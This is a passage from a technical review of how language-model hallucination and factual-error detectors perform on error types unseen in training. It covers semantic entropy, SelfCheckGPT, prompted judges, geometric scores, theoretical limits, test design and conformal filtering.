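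For probes, the evidence more strongly suggests that detection depends on having seen similar data in training. Alvarez and Baheri's student model did badly on whichever dataset was left out of its training, and Azizian and colleagues' mixed-task probes had the same problem. Combining lie datasets also didn't help Hopkins and colleagues' detectors catch types of lie missing from the training data.

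A larger pretrained model may offer more than either kind of broad training. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored between 6 and 31 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter version on each of 11 datasets from LLM-AggreFact. Both models were prompted, with no training for the task. Pretraining may have included some of the test data, and these results aren't broken down by error type either. Large models are also expensive to use as detectors. In *MiniCheck* (2024), checking about 13,000 test examples cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with the best of the trained models.

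## Can a detector work without labelled errors?

If detectors miss unseen types of error because their training labels cover only some types, one remedy is to do without labelled errors. A label-free detector looks for some other sign of a mistake, such as a generator changing its answer when asked again. Such a detector may still catch some errors much more often than others, and most methods called label-free still use labels from some source.

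### Semantic entropy

A model that knows an answer tends to repeat it, and a model that is guessing tends to give different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turn this into a score in three steps:

1. The generator answers the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. An entailment check compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France.
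3. The score is the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the answers in each group.

(The full version weights answers by the probability the generator gave them. The version with plain counts works about as well.)

Suppose a model that hasn't been given the council report is asked ten times, "When did the council approve the bridge?" It answers March seven times, May twice and July once. These three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.80 nats (using natural logarithms). The entropy would reach its maximum of 2.30 if all ten answers were different, and would be 0 if they were all the same, even if they were all "May", which is wrong.

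The method therefore misses errors that a model makes consistently. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They exclude misconceptions learned from the training text and systematic failures of reasoning. Whether the method can catch an error thus depends on the error's cause rather than its type. It can catch a swapped date if the model was guessing, but will miss the same swapped date if the model has learned it as a fact.

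The score also applies to the question as a whole, so in the example the correct answer "March" and the wrong answer "July" both get 0.80. Grouping errors can also cause false alarms. Llama 2 gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", and the check put these in separate groups because the year doesn't imply the day.

Averaged over five question sets and six models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. A probe on the final hidden state scored 0.687, and it did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. The comparison probably favoured semantic entropy, because Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that come with some of the questions, which makes models guess more often, and gave the probe only 400 training examples per dataset. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on far more data, and these beat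 semantic entropy on most of their tests. However, the 0.790 is lowered by consistent errors, which semantic entropy was not designed to catch.

Longer texts need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may simply mention different things. The method split GPT-4's text into single claims, and a model wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the score for a claim was the average entropy over its questions. With four answers (three new ones and the original claim), a single question can produce only five different scores, so averaging over several questions allows finer distinctions between claims. The method beat two prompted baselines on 150 claims about 21 people.

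### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied the same idea to whole passages a year earlier. The generator writes 20 more passages from the same prompt, and the detector compares each sentence of the original with all of them. In the version with an entailment model, the score of sentence i is

S(i) = (1/N) Σₙ P(contradiction | sentence i, passage n)

where N is 20. If 15 passages contradict the sentence with a probability of 0.9 and five with a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.70.

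The five versions of SelfCheckGPT depend on very different amounts of supervision. The entailment version uses a model trained on MNLI's human labels of what contradicts what. It leaves out MNLI's third label, "neutral", which best fits an invented detail that the other passages never mention. The score for such a detail therefore depends on whether the model rates entailment or contradiction as more likely, though neither fits. Another version asks a language model "Is the sentence supported by the context above?" and counts each "no" as 1. That suits invented details better, but it relies on the model's earlier training to judge support, and Manakul and colleagues found that weaker models couldn't do it. The remaining versions compare sentences by the similarity of their word vectors, by the answers to multiple-choice questions, or by word counts.

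Only the word-count version needs no previously trained model. It fits a tiny language model to the passages and gives a high score to sentences whose words are rare in those passages. If it counts single words, it will miss merged events for the same reason as Rule A, the shortcut that flags new names and numbers. One module of *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework, also uses single-word counts but adds up the probabilities of words with very similar meanings. This should reduce false alarms on synonyms but wouldn't help with merged events.

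Manakul and colleagues tested their method, SelfCheckGPT, on 238 passages that GPT-3 wrote about subjects with Wikipedia articles. Annotators found inaccuracies in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. SelfCheckGPT did considerably better than scores based on GPT-3's own word probabilities, but such an unreliable generator makes the test easier. A better generator may get most facts right but repeat the same few learned errors in each sample, and sampling misses errors of this kind.

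### Entailment models and prompted judges

When a source is available, an entailment model can compare the claim with it directly, so the detector does not need repeated answers. SummaC-ZS does this without having been trained on any errors made by a generator.

An entailment model has, however, trained on errors of another sort. Each MNLI pair labelled "contradiction" or "neutral" contains a claim that its text doesn't support. If few of these pairs contain a given type of error, the model has effectively not seen that error. For example, the BERT models that McCoy, Min and Linzen trained on MNLI often failed on claims that swapped subject and object. By the strict definition, an entailment model isn't label-free, because it learned from labels made for a different task.

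It is harder to tell whether prompted judges work without labelled errors. Their developers have usually trained them to follow instructions, using human ratings and worked examples from many tasks. Some of those tasks may have involved finding factual errors, and outsiders rarely have the data to check. When GPT-5 beats trained detectors on new summaries, or a large prompted model beats fine-tuned lie detectors on new types of lie, the reason could be general ability or training on a much broader set of labels.

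Many prompts also contain labelled examples. P(True) shows a model several sampled answers to a question, asks whether the most likely one is true, and uses the probability of "true" as the score. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version whose prompt included up to 20 solved examples, so they describe it as supervised "in-context". It averaged 0.698, well below semantic entropy, but improved with larger models.

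Examples in a prompt may teach a model only the form of the answer. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (Seo, Moon and Lim, 2025) reports that Llama-3-8B got only 2% of a balanced set of yes-or-no judgments right without examples, and 74% with two. Guessing would score 50%, so the model scored 2% because it mostly failed to give a usable answer, not because it judged poorly.

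### The threshold

Developers often use labelled data to choose the threshold for a label-free score. A detector can't learn what merged events look like from a single number, but the threshold can still make its performance depend on the type of error. Suppose the labelled errors are wild guesses with an entropy of around 1.8, and the developer sets the threshold at 1.2. If a new type of error typically splits ten answers into groups of 7, 2 and 1, its entropy will be 0.80, and the detector will miss it because that is below the threshold.

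A developer can set a threshold without labelled errors, for example by flagging the most suspicious 10% of statements or by using statements known to be correct to hold the false-alarm rate at 5%. Neither approach guarantees a particular recall. Developers may also use labelled errors to choose other settings, such as the layer of the network or the wording of a prompt. *FactSelfCheck* (2025), a successor to SelfCheckGPT, emphasises that it has no parameters to tune and calls an earlier method's use of the GPT-3 passages methodologically problematic.

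### Detectors on unseen models

The case for label-free methods looks strongest when the answers come from a model the trained detector has not seen. In a pilot for *CHORD*, classifiers were trained on one model's labelled activations and then tested on another model's answers. Across five pairs of models, their AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52. On the same task, perplexity scored about 0.63 and semantic entropy about 0.75, and neither needed training.

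Alvarez and Baheri's student network had the same trouble with another model's hidden states. CHORD divides the hidden states into blocks and learns from the relations between blocks in different layers and at different words, rather than relying on the raw numbers. These relations are more alike across models than the raw numbers are. During training, CHORD repeatedly treats one of the known models as new and favours changes that also help on that model.

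CHORD trains on labelled answers. In the main test, the trained detectors learned from two families of models and were tested on a third. The table gives AUROC averaged over eight target models, calculated from the published scores where the paper gives no average. The first column of scores covers TruthfulQA, HaluEval, TriviaQA and CoQA. MBPP consists of short programming tasks, and xLAM tests whether a model calls software tools correctly.

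| Detector | Trained on labelled errors | Four question sets | GSM8K | MBPP | xLAM | All seven |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CHORD | yes | 0.802 | 0.830 | 0.734 | 0.856 | 0.804 |
| InterrogateLLM | no | 0.710 | 0.730 | 0.694 | 0.742 | 0.715 |
| Semantic entropy | no | 0.701 | 0.721 | 0.657 | 0.730 | 0.701 |
| Perplexity | no | 0.650 | 0.656 | 0.620 | 0.677 | 0.651 |
| Confidence stated in words | no | 0.526 | 0.536 | 0.506 | 0.553 | 0.528 |
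| SAPLMA | yes | 0.517 | 0.528 | 0.488 | 0.539 | 0.518 |

The best and the worst detector in the table both used labels. CHORD came first in all 56 combinations of model and benchmark, whereas SAPLMA, the best of the four older trained methods, was barely above chance. Models' stated confidence, which requires no labels, was also almost useless. CHORD's advantage also depended on its design, since its average fell to 0.727 without the step that imitates a new model and to 0.708, slightly below InterrogateLLM, without the part that learns relations.

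Although the model was new, most of the error types in the test had probably appeared in the training data, because both sets of questions came from the same seven benchmarks. A second experiment is a slightly better test of unseen error types. It kept the model fixed and left one benchmark out of training at a time, which may have left out some error types too. CHORD scored 0.780 and InterrogateLLM 0.715. The older trained methods did much better than they had on new models, but still worse than InterrogateLLM. The paper doesn't break the results down by error type.

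### Prompted judges and the word "not"

Label-free methods also handle some types of error or correct statement badly. Seo and colleagues found one such type, negated statements, by adding a single "not" to statements from existing test sets. This makes true statements false and often makes false statements true. For example, negating the false claim that the musician Richard Hawley is a chef produces a correct statement.

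GPT-4o wrote the negated statements, and an example was kept only if three runs of the same model agreed that the new label was right. This left 1,950 of 6,257 examples, and the researchers checked them all by hand. Four small models judged both versions of each statement, with two labelled examples in the prompt. The table gives their accuracy in per cent before and after negation. Labels were balanced, so guessing would score 50%.

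| Judge | Answers | Dialogue | Summaries | Biographies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 48.3 → 49.5 | 61.5 → 49.8 | 47.5 → 46.3 | 61.7 → 46.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.5 → 55.3 | 78.3 → 45.0 | 66.0 → 51.8 | 67.9 → 46.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.0 → 52.0 | 70.5 → 51.0 | 59.5 → 51.3 | 64.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.3 → 27.8 | 74.3 → 51.5 | 56.3 → 46.8 | 58.7 → 50.2 |

Most of the judges that had done well fell to about the level of guessing, mainly because they flagged correct statements as errors. Mistral flagged nearly all the negated answers, dialogue and summaries. Across the three, it caught 578 of 600 errors but accepted only 39 of 600 correct statements. Putting four examples in the prompt, some of them negated, didn't solve the problem, and neither did asking the models to reason step by step.

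These judges are small, and the result may not hold for frontier models. Some of the correct statements are also ones people would rarely write, such as that a musician isn't a chef. Still, the models had this bias without being trained on a labelled set for error detection. The biographies in the last column are Manakul and colleagues' GPT-3 passages, but Seo and colleagues used them only as test material, so the experiment doesn't show how well SelfCheckGPT's sampling works on negation.

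### What geometric scores measure

Some label-free scores come from the shape of a model's internal states. For a response of m tokens, put the hidden states from one layer into a matrix H with one row per token, and let λ₁ to λₘ be the eigenvalues of HHᵀ. The "hidden score" is

(1/m) Σᵢ ln λᵢ

which is large if the tokens' vectors point in many different directions and small if they nearly repeat each other. "Matrix entropy" measures how evenly the eigenvalues share their total, and the "attention score" how much each token attends to itself.

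Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested these scores on responses that each had one planted fault. The questions asked for a product, the year of an event, or the number of times a word occurs in a list. Slides by Yeats and colleagues illustrate the faults with the problem 4 × 3. A wrong response gives 15, a hedged one gives "maybe 12", and an incoherent one gives 11 and then 12. An irrelevant response answers a different question, and an incomplete one stops before giving the number. Llama-3.1-8B processed the responses but did not write them. The table gives AUROC for the most severe version of each fault, with all three kinds of question mixed.

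| Score | Wrong | Hedged | Irrelevant | Incoherent | Incomplete |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hidden score | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Attention score | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

All three scores did poorly on the plain factual errors in the first column, but much better on irrelevant replies, which needn't contain a false statement. If a test set labels both kinds of fault "hallucination", a geometric score could therefore look like a good detector of factual errors when it mostly detects replies that don't fit the question.

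An AUROC of 0.03 is far worse than guessing. It means the hidden score was lower, and so less suspicious, for nearly every incoherent response than for the correct ones. Repetition may explain this, because a repeated sentence adds vectors that resemble earlier ones, which lowers the score. Reversing the score would give 0.97 on incoherent responses but make it fail on irrelevant ones. Without labelled examples of a fault, there may be no way to know whether high or low scores should count as suspicious. The published figures also rely on labels to choose the layer, since each is the best result from any of the model's 32 layers.

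On wrong answers alone, the hidden score did much better within some kinds of question than across all of them. It reached 0.92 on multiplication and 0.69 on history, but only 0.53 on counting, against 0.57 on the mixture. The typical score differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so a single ranking mostly sorted responses by subject. A change of domain can therefore hurt a label-free method, even though the method has no training domain.

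Yeats and colleagues correct for this by comparing each response with altered copies of itself. They make six copies by adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 or 5 to the number in the answer, score each one, and measure how many standard deviations the original's score is from their average. A correct answer should score lower than its altered copies. On the mildest wrong answers, this correction raised the AUROC of the hidden score from 0.56 to 0.96 and that of the attention score from 0.55 to 0.89.

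The correction needs no labelled errors, but the developer must know where the error would be and what form it would take. Adding 2 to a number is easy. For a sentence that might merge two events, the equivalent would be to make copies with the events' objects or dates exchanged, and a developer who had never thought of merged events wouldn't do that.

A newer geometric score measures something close to semantic entropy. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that, in the layer before the output, hallucinated responses lie nearer than correct ones to the boundaries between possible next words. If a short distance to a boundary means that the model was close to writing something else, this score should also miss the model's confident errors.

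### What a detector can learn from correct statements

Another option is to train only on correct statements and flag whatever doesn't fit. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines how far this could work with unlimited data and computing time.

In their model, a "language" is the set of all statements that are true in one possible world, and the detector has a list of candidate languages. One of them, K, describes the real world. G is the set of statements the generator can produce, and the generator hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. The detector receives true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement appears eventually. It can also check whether a given statement is in G. After each statement it receives, the detector judges whether the generator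 hallucinates, and it succeeds if its judgements are all correct from some point on. It judges the generator as a whole and doesn't identify which statements are wrong.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate this with whole numbers. Language Lᵢ contains the multiples of i, so L₂ is 2, 4, 6 and so on. If K is L₂, a generator that produces the multiples of 4 doesn't hallucinate, but one that produces the multiples of 3 does, because some of them, such as 3 and 9, are odd.

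They prove that a detector can succeed if and only if the list of languages is identifiable, meaning that a learner who receives the true statements will eventually settle on K. The proof has two halves:

- Suppose a learner can identify K. The detector runs the learner, takes its current guess, and checks more and more statements to see whether any is in G but not in the guess. Once the guess is right, a hallucination will turn up if there is one.
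- Suppose instead that a detector exists. A learner can test each candidate language by pretending that it is a generator's output. If the candidate lacks some true statement, that statement eventually rules it out. If it contains everything in K and more, the detector will eventually say that it hallucinates. The learner always picks the first candidate on the list that has survived both tests.

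The paper says that no detector exists for the multiples, but this appears to be a mistake. The smallest number in Lᵢ, the set of multiples of i, is i itself, and it must eventually appear. A learner that always guesses Lₙ, where n is the smallest number seen so far, will therefore end up with the right language. If the numbers arrive as 12, 8, 10, 2, the guesses are L₁₂, L₈, L₈ and L₂, and they never change after that. By the paper's own theorem, detection is then possible. In this example, the detector can reject a generator that produces the multiples of 3 because 3 is not in L₂.

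The theorem still holds, and a different list of candidates gives a case where detection is impossible. Let the candidates be {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all whole numbers, and let G be the set of all whole numbers. Suppose we show the detector the number 1 repeatedly. If K is {1}, the generator hallucinates, so the detector must eventually report that it does. Once it has, we show it 2 repeatedly. K might now be {1, 2}, so the detector must again report that the generator hallucinates. We continue with 3, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, so this is a valid presentation of the set of all whole numbers. If K is that set, the generator never hallucinates, yet the detector has reported infinitely often that it does.

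Correct statements never rule out a larger language, because a statement that hasn't turned up may be false or may just not have turned up yet. A list is identifiable only if each language on it has a finite "tell-tale", a set of its members that no smaller candidate also contains. The tell-tale of Lᵢ is the single number i. In the second list, the set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale, because every finite set of whole numbers also fits inside some {1, …, n}. According to *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026), even the collection of all regular languages, those that a machine with a fixed memory can recognise, fails this condition.

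### Why past errors don't restore the guarantee

Karbasi and colleagues prove, however, that a detector can succeed for every countable list of languages if it receives both true and false statements with their labels. They conclude that expert-labelled examples, especially false ones, are essential to hallucination detection.

In the proof, the detector checks whether each statement labelled "false" is in G. If it finds one that is, it classifies the generator as hallucinating, and otherwise as not hallucinating. This works because the theorem assumes that every possible statement eventually arrives with a label. Any falsehood the generator can produce will therefore be labelled at some point, so the detector never has to recognise an error without a label.

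A real training set is a fixed collection of past errors. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs, so the following example is an inference from their proof, not one of their results. Suppose the collection contains only swapped dates and negations, and the generator's only errors are merged events. The detector in the proof would look up each labelled error, find none in G, and always report that the generator doesn't hallucinate.

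A cleverer detector might do better, but a fixed set of labelled errors can't guarantee that it will. Suppose the number 0, which is false in every candidate world, is added to the impossible list above and given to the detector as a labelled error. The label doesn't show which candidate is the real one, so the argument with 1, 2 and 3 still holds. Labelled errors help only if they distinguish between the candidates that correct statements leave open. So although the positive theorem supports using labelled errors, it doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch types of error it hasn't seen.

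The negative theorem doesn't rule out semantic entropy or probes, because they use information that its model leaves out. Karbasi and colleagues state the theorem for detectors "without additional assumptions or signals", and their detector learns only which statements are true and which statements the generator can produce. Semantic entropy uses how often the generator gives each answer, and a probe uses activations.

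The theorem is even less relevant to claims that come with a source. The detector doesn't have to infer from examples which world it is in, because the council report shows whether the council approved the tunnel. The difficulty is reading the report correctly. That depends on how well the detector interprets language, which the theorem doesn't account for.

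## How should detection of unseen error types be tested?

Developers have to measure a detector's recall on merged events because no theorem gives it. Most published experiments changed several things at once or reported only an overall score. A better test uses standard tools but needs more labelled errors than most studies have collected.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a developer has labelled errors in summaries of council reports by generator A, and leaves merged events out of the training data. The trained detector can then face four tests:

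| Test | Error types | Domain | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | swaps, negations | council reports | A |
| New type | merged events | council reports | A |
| New domain | swaps, negations | medical notes | A |
| New generator | swaps, negations | council reports | B |

Each of the last three tests differs from the first in one respect, so a drop in recall has one main suspect. The procedure has these steps:

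1. Write down the labelling rule and the list of error types, and have two people label each error. Labels need this care because existing ones are often wrong, as the conflicting labels in AggreFact show.
2. Split the data by source document, so that no report appears in both training and test sets.
3. Train one detector without merged events and another with them. Give both the same number of examples and the same share of errors, adding extra swaps and negations to replace the missing merged events. Repeat the training several times, since McCoy and colleagues' 100 versions of BERT differed widely on unfamiliar claims.
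4. Choose a threshold on familiar validation data, for example the one that flags 5% of correct statements, and keep it for all four tests.
5. Report recall for each error type, along with the false-alarm rate in each test.

The fixed threshold matters because a detector can fail at that threshold while its AUROC stays high. Suppose suspicion scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for correct statements and 2 for familiar errors. A threshold of 1.64 gives a false-alarm rate of 5% and a recall of 64%, and the AUROC is 0.92. If every score drops by 1 in a new domain, the AUROC stays at 0.92 because the ranking is the same, but recall falls to 26%. If every score rises by 1 instead, recall rises to 91%, but so does the false-alarm rate, to 26%.

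AUROC falls when a new error type scores lower than the familiar ones, because the scores of correct statements don't change, but it may still look acceptable. For example, if merged events have a mean score of 1, the AUROC is 0.76, yet the detector misses about three quarters of them.

### Two baselines

One baseline should use only superficial features, such as the claim's length, how many of its words don't appear in the source, and whether it contains "not". If this baseline catches merged events as often as the detector does, the detector's recall is no evidence that it checks whether the source supports the claim. A crude rule of this kind nearly matched a leading detector on RAGTruth.

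Developers can also remove superficial clues from the test. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) describes a benchmark of 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, in which correct answers match the style of the wrong ones. A detector then can't succeed just by flagging longer or more assertive answers.

The other baseline is the same underlying model without training on labelled errors, prompted for a score. Its threshold should also be set to give a 5% false-alarm rate on the validation data. Otherwise, it could seem to have better recall only because it flags more, as may have happened in Xie and colleagues' experiment.

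### How many errors the test needs

A 95% confidence interval for a recall of r, measured on n errors, extends roughly

1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

in each direction. With 30 held-out errors and a recall of 60%, this is 1.96 × √(0.24/30) = 0.175, or about 17 points either way. True recall could plausibly be 45% or 75%. Getting the margin down to 10 points takes 93 errors, and 5 points takes 369.

Testing two detectors on the same errors can reduce the margin of error on the difference between them. Suppose a detector trained on all error types catches 80 of 100 merged events, and one trained without merged events catches 60. If each detector were tested on a separate set of 100 errors, the margin on the 20-point difference would be about 12 points. If both were tested on the same 100 errors, and the first caught 24 that the second missed while the second caught 4 that the first missed, the margin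 would be just under 10 points.

Errors from the same document provide less information than independent ones. If a test set has n errors, with m from each document, and the detector's results on two errors from the same document have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With ten errors from each of 30 reports and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 errors provide about as much information as 107 independent ones.

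### What diagnostic sets can and can't show

Real merged-event errors may be too rare to collect by the hundred. Testers can instead build a diagnostic set by adding known errors to correct text, so they know the type of every error and can make as many as they need.

In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) added one, two or three errors to reference summaries and checked whether the scores of ten automatic metrics fell as the number of errors rose. None of the metrics was a detector trained on labelled errors, but the results show how such a test can mislead. On XSum, the average score from FEQA, a question-answering metric like QAFactEval, fell from 27.9 for the original summaries to 15.8 after three entity errors, but only to 26.1 after three errors of other kinds. The reported correlation between the number of errors and the score was −1.00 in both cases. It was calculated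 from just three averages, which lie close to a straight line even when that line is almost flat.

FEQA also failed on real text. On 250 model-written summaries, its correlation with the level of factual error was 0.04, whereas a useful metric's correlation should be clearly negative. The best of the ten metrics reached only −0.17. Gabriel and colleagues had chosen their injected errors from the types that made up 96% of errors in a sample of generated summaries, so matching the error types wasn't enough to make the test realistic.

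In *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021) read 140 mistakes made by the detector FactCC and wrote four programs to produce similar cases. One program swaps words for their antonyms, a kind of error that FactCC's training data lacked. The others edit numbers, replace names and cut phrases from sentences. They applied each program to six sets of claims, producing 24 diagnostic sets.

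They then trained FactCC on half its original data, with and without about 35,000 examples made by the same programs. The table gives plain accuracy in per cent on one of the six sets, a set of generated news summaries.

| Test claims | Without the added examples | With them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unaltered | 88.3 | 88.1 |
| Antonym swaps | 9.0 | 80.5 |
| Edited numbers | 52.2 | 87.0 |
| Replaced names | 82.1 | 87.3 |
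| Shortened sentences | 86.1 | 96.7 |

The antonym set contains only errors, so accuracy on it is recall. Recall rose from 9% to 80% while accuracy on the unaltered summaries barely changed, so the ordinary test revealed neither the weakness nor the repair. However, the improved detector had trained on output from the same program that generated the antonym set. The 80% therefore measures recall on a type of error the detector had already seen, and testing it on unseen errors would require a different type.

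Recall alone is also misleading here. The original FactCC's recall was 63% on antonym swaps made from reference summaries, compared with 13% on the generated summaries, but its accuracy on the unaltered references was only 41%. If all of those references count as correct, it flagged 59% of correct claims and 63% of wrong ones, so it could barely tell them apart.

*SummEdits* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) provides better examples of correct summaries for comparison. An annotator verified a summary, GPT-3.5 wrote many small edits of it, and the same annotator decided which edits introduced an error. The annotator had already read the document, so could judge each edit quickly, and a new domain cost about $300. The benchmark has 6,348 edited summaries in ten domains. Harmless and harmful edits change about the same number of words, so a detector can't succeed by flagging every change.

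The table gives balanced accuracy for summaries that contain each type of error.

| Detector | Changed entity or phrase | Antonym | Invented fact | Negation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DAE | 52.0 | 53.0 | 52.9 | 53.9 |
| QAFactEval | 61.4 | 65.0 | 64.3 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 82.2 | 81.3 | 87.0 | 92.7 |

These columns overlap, because many summaries contain more than one type of error. Average accuracy across the detectors rose from 59.2% on summaries with one type to 74.1% on those with four, so a negation may seem easy to catch partly because of the errors around it. Testers who want results by type should put one error in each text. Laban and colleagues warn that the mix of error types depends heavily on the model and prompt that produce the edits. They also dropped about 6% of edits as borderline, though a detector in use has to handle such cases.

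Newer diagnostic sets address some of these limits. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserts 13 types of error into medical answers and compares each altered answer with its original. Results were very similar across the three models used to insert the errors, which reduces the concern about relying on one model. However, all three were still language models asked to make mistakes.

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, had a model write five versions of each answer, from correct to badly wrong. Two evaluators compared 100 of these versions with versions written by human experts, without knowing which was which, and rated 85% of the pairs as ties. This design tests whether a metric detects that an answer is getting worse. It is less useful for finding an error type that the metric misses, because each version keeps the errors of the previous one. In *CTest-Metric*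 (2026), a similar test for reports on CT scans, the metrics behaved alike when a report had few errors and diverged only when it had many. Testing with heavily damaged text can therefore overstate how sensitive a detector is to a single mistake.

A diagnostic set is most useful for finding failures. A detector that misses merged events planted in the set probably has a real weakness, but one that catches them still has to pass a test on errors that a generator made on its own.

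### Why conformal guarantees don't cover new types

Conformal prediction, which Azizian and colleagues used to set cut-offs for their probes, can also filter generated text. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced this use in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). Their method splits an answer into claims, scores each claim on how likely it is to be true, and deletes those that score too low. To choose the cut-off, a developer takes answers with labelled claims and finds, for each answer, the lowest cut-off that would remove all its false claims.

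With 99 labelled answers and a target of 90%, the method uses the 90th smallest of these 99 cut-offs. A new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, but it is unknown. If the new answer is exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that any ordering of the 100 answers is equally likely, its cut-off is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The 90th smallest cut-off therefore has at least a 90% chance of being high enough for the new answer.

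Now suppose the generator starts merging events in 30% of its answers, and the scorer rates these false claims above the chosen cut-off, so the filter keeps them all. Even if the filter works as before on the other answers, only 0.70 × 0.90 = 63% of the filtered answers will be free of errors.

Even when nothing has changed, the filter can also meet the guarantee while missing an entire type of error, because the guarantee covers answers on average. If merged events occur in only 5% of answers, the filter can miss all of them and still meet the 90% target.

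Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, made false claims more common in new answers by replacing some true claims with plausible false ones. The share of fully correct answers fell well below the target. Adding enough false claims to the labelled data brought the share back to the target, but the resulting cut-off was stricter and left many more answers empty. An empty answer counts as correct, so a test of a filter should also report how many answers the filter leaves empty.

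Even a change in how the model runs can break the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) used the same models and multiple-choice questions throughout but varied the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, and the numerical precision of the weights. With a target of 90%, the method's sets of candidate answers included the right one 90.2% of the time when the settings matched and 63.9% when they didn't. A test report should therefore record these settings too.

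Some newer methods reweight the labelled answers to resemble the new ones. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how far the error rate can differ from its target, provided that the change is a covariate shift and the weights have an upper limit. As with reweighting in training, no finite weight can make up for merged events that are missing from the labelled data. With the true weights, the cut-off would become infinite and the filter would meet the guarantee by deleting everything, which would make it useless.

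Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, compute weights from the prompts alone, so the weights won't change if users keep asking the same questions but an updated generator starts merging events. The researchers also point out that in the general case the loss of coverage depends on a distance between old and new data that nobody can estimate without labels for the new data.

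### Checking what the detector did not flag

Those labels have to include unflagged text, because the types that the detector misses are underrepresented among its flags.

Suppose a detector checks 100,000 statements in a month and flags 4,000, of which reviewers confirm 3,000 as errors. They then check 500 statements chosen at random from the 96,000 that the detector passed, and find ten errors. That is 2%, so the estimated number of missed errors is 0.02 × 96,000 = 1,920, and estimated recall is

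3,000 / (3,000 + 1,920) = 61%.

Because ten is a small number, the 95% interval for the missed share is wide, from about 1.0% to 3.6%. Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 46% to 76%.

The sample can be more informative about a single error type. If eight of the ten missed errors are merged events, the estimated total of missed errors of that type is 8/500 × 96,000 = 1,536. If only 60 of the 3,000 confirmed errors were merged events, recall on that type is about 4%, with an interval of roughly 2% to 8%, so even this small sample shows that the detector misses nearly all of them.

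Detectors may miss many errors even when a sample of unflagged statements contains none. If 300 randomly chosen unflagged statements are all correct, the share of errors could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit is about 3/n, where n is the sample size), or 960 errors among the 96,000.

Reviewers can check a larger share of some unflagged statements, such as those just below the threshold, as long as they weight the results. If they check 250 of the 6,000 statements nearest the threshold and 250 of the other 90,000, each error they find in the first group counts as 24 and each in the second as 360. The second group still needs checking because the detector may be confident that a merged event is correct.

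Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly mark 1% of correct statements as errors, a sample of 500 will contain about five of these false errors, half the number of real errors in the example. A second person should therefore check every error the detector apparently missed, and reviewers should see flagged and unflagged statements mixed together without knowing which are which. A literature search in October 2026 found no published audit of this kind for a factual-error detector, though companies may run them privately.
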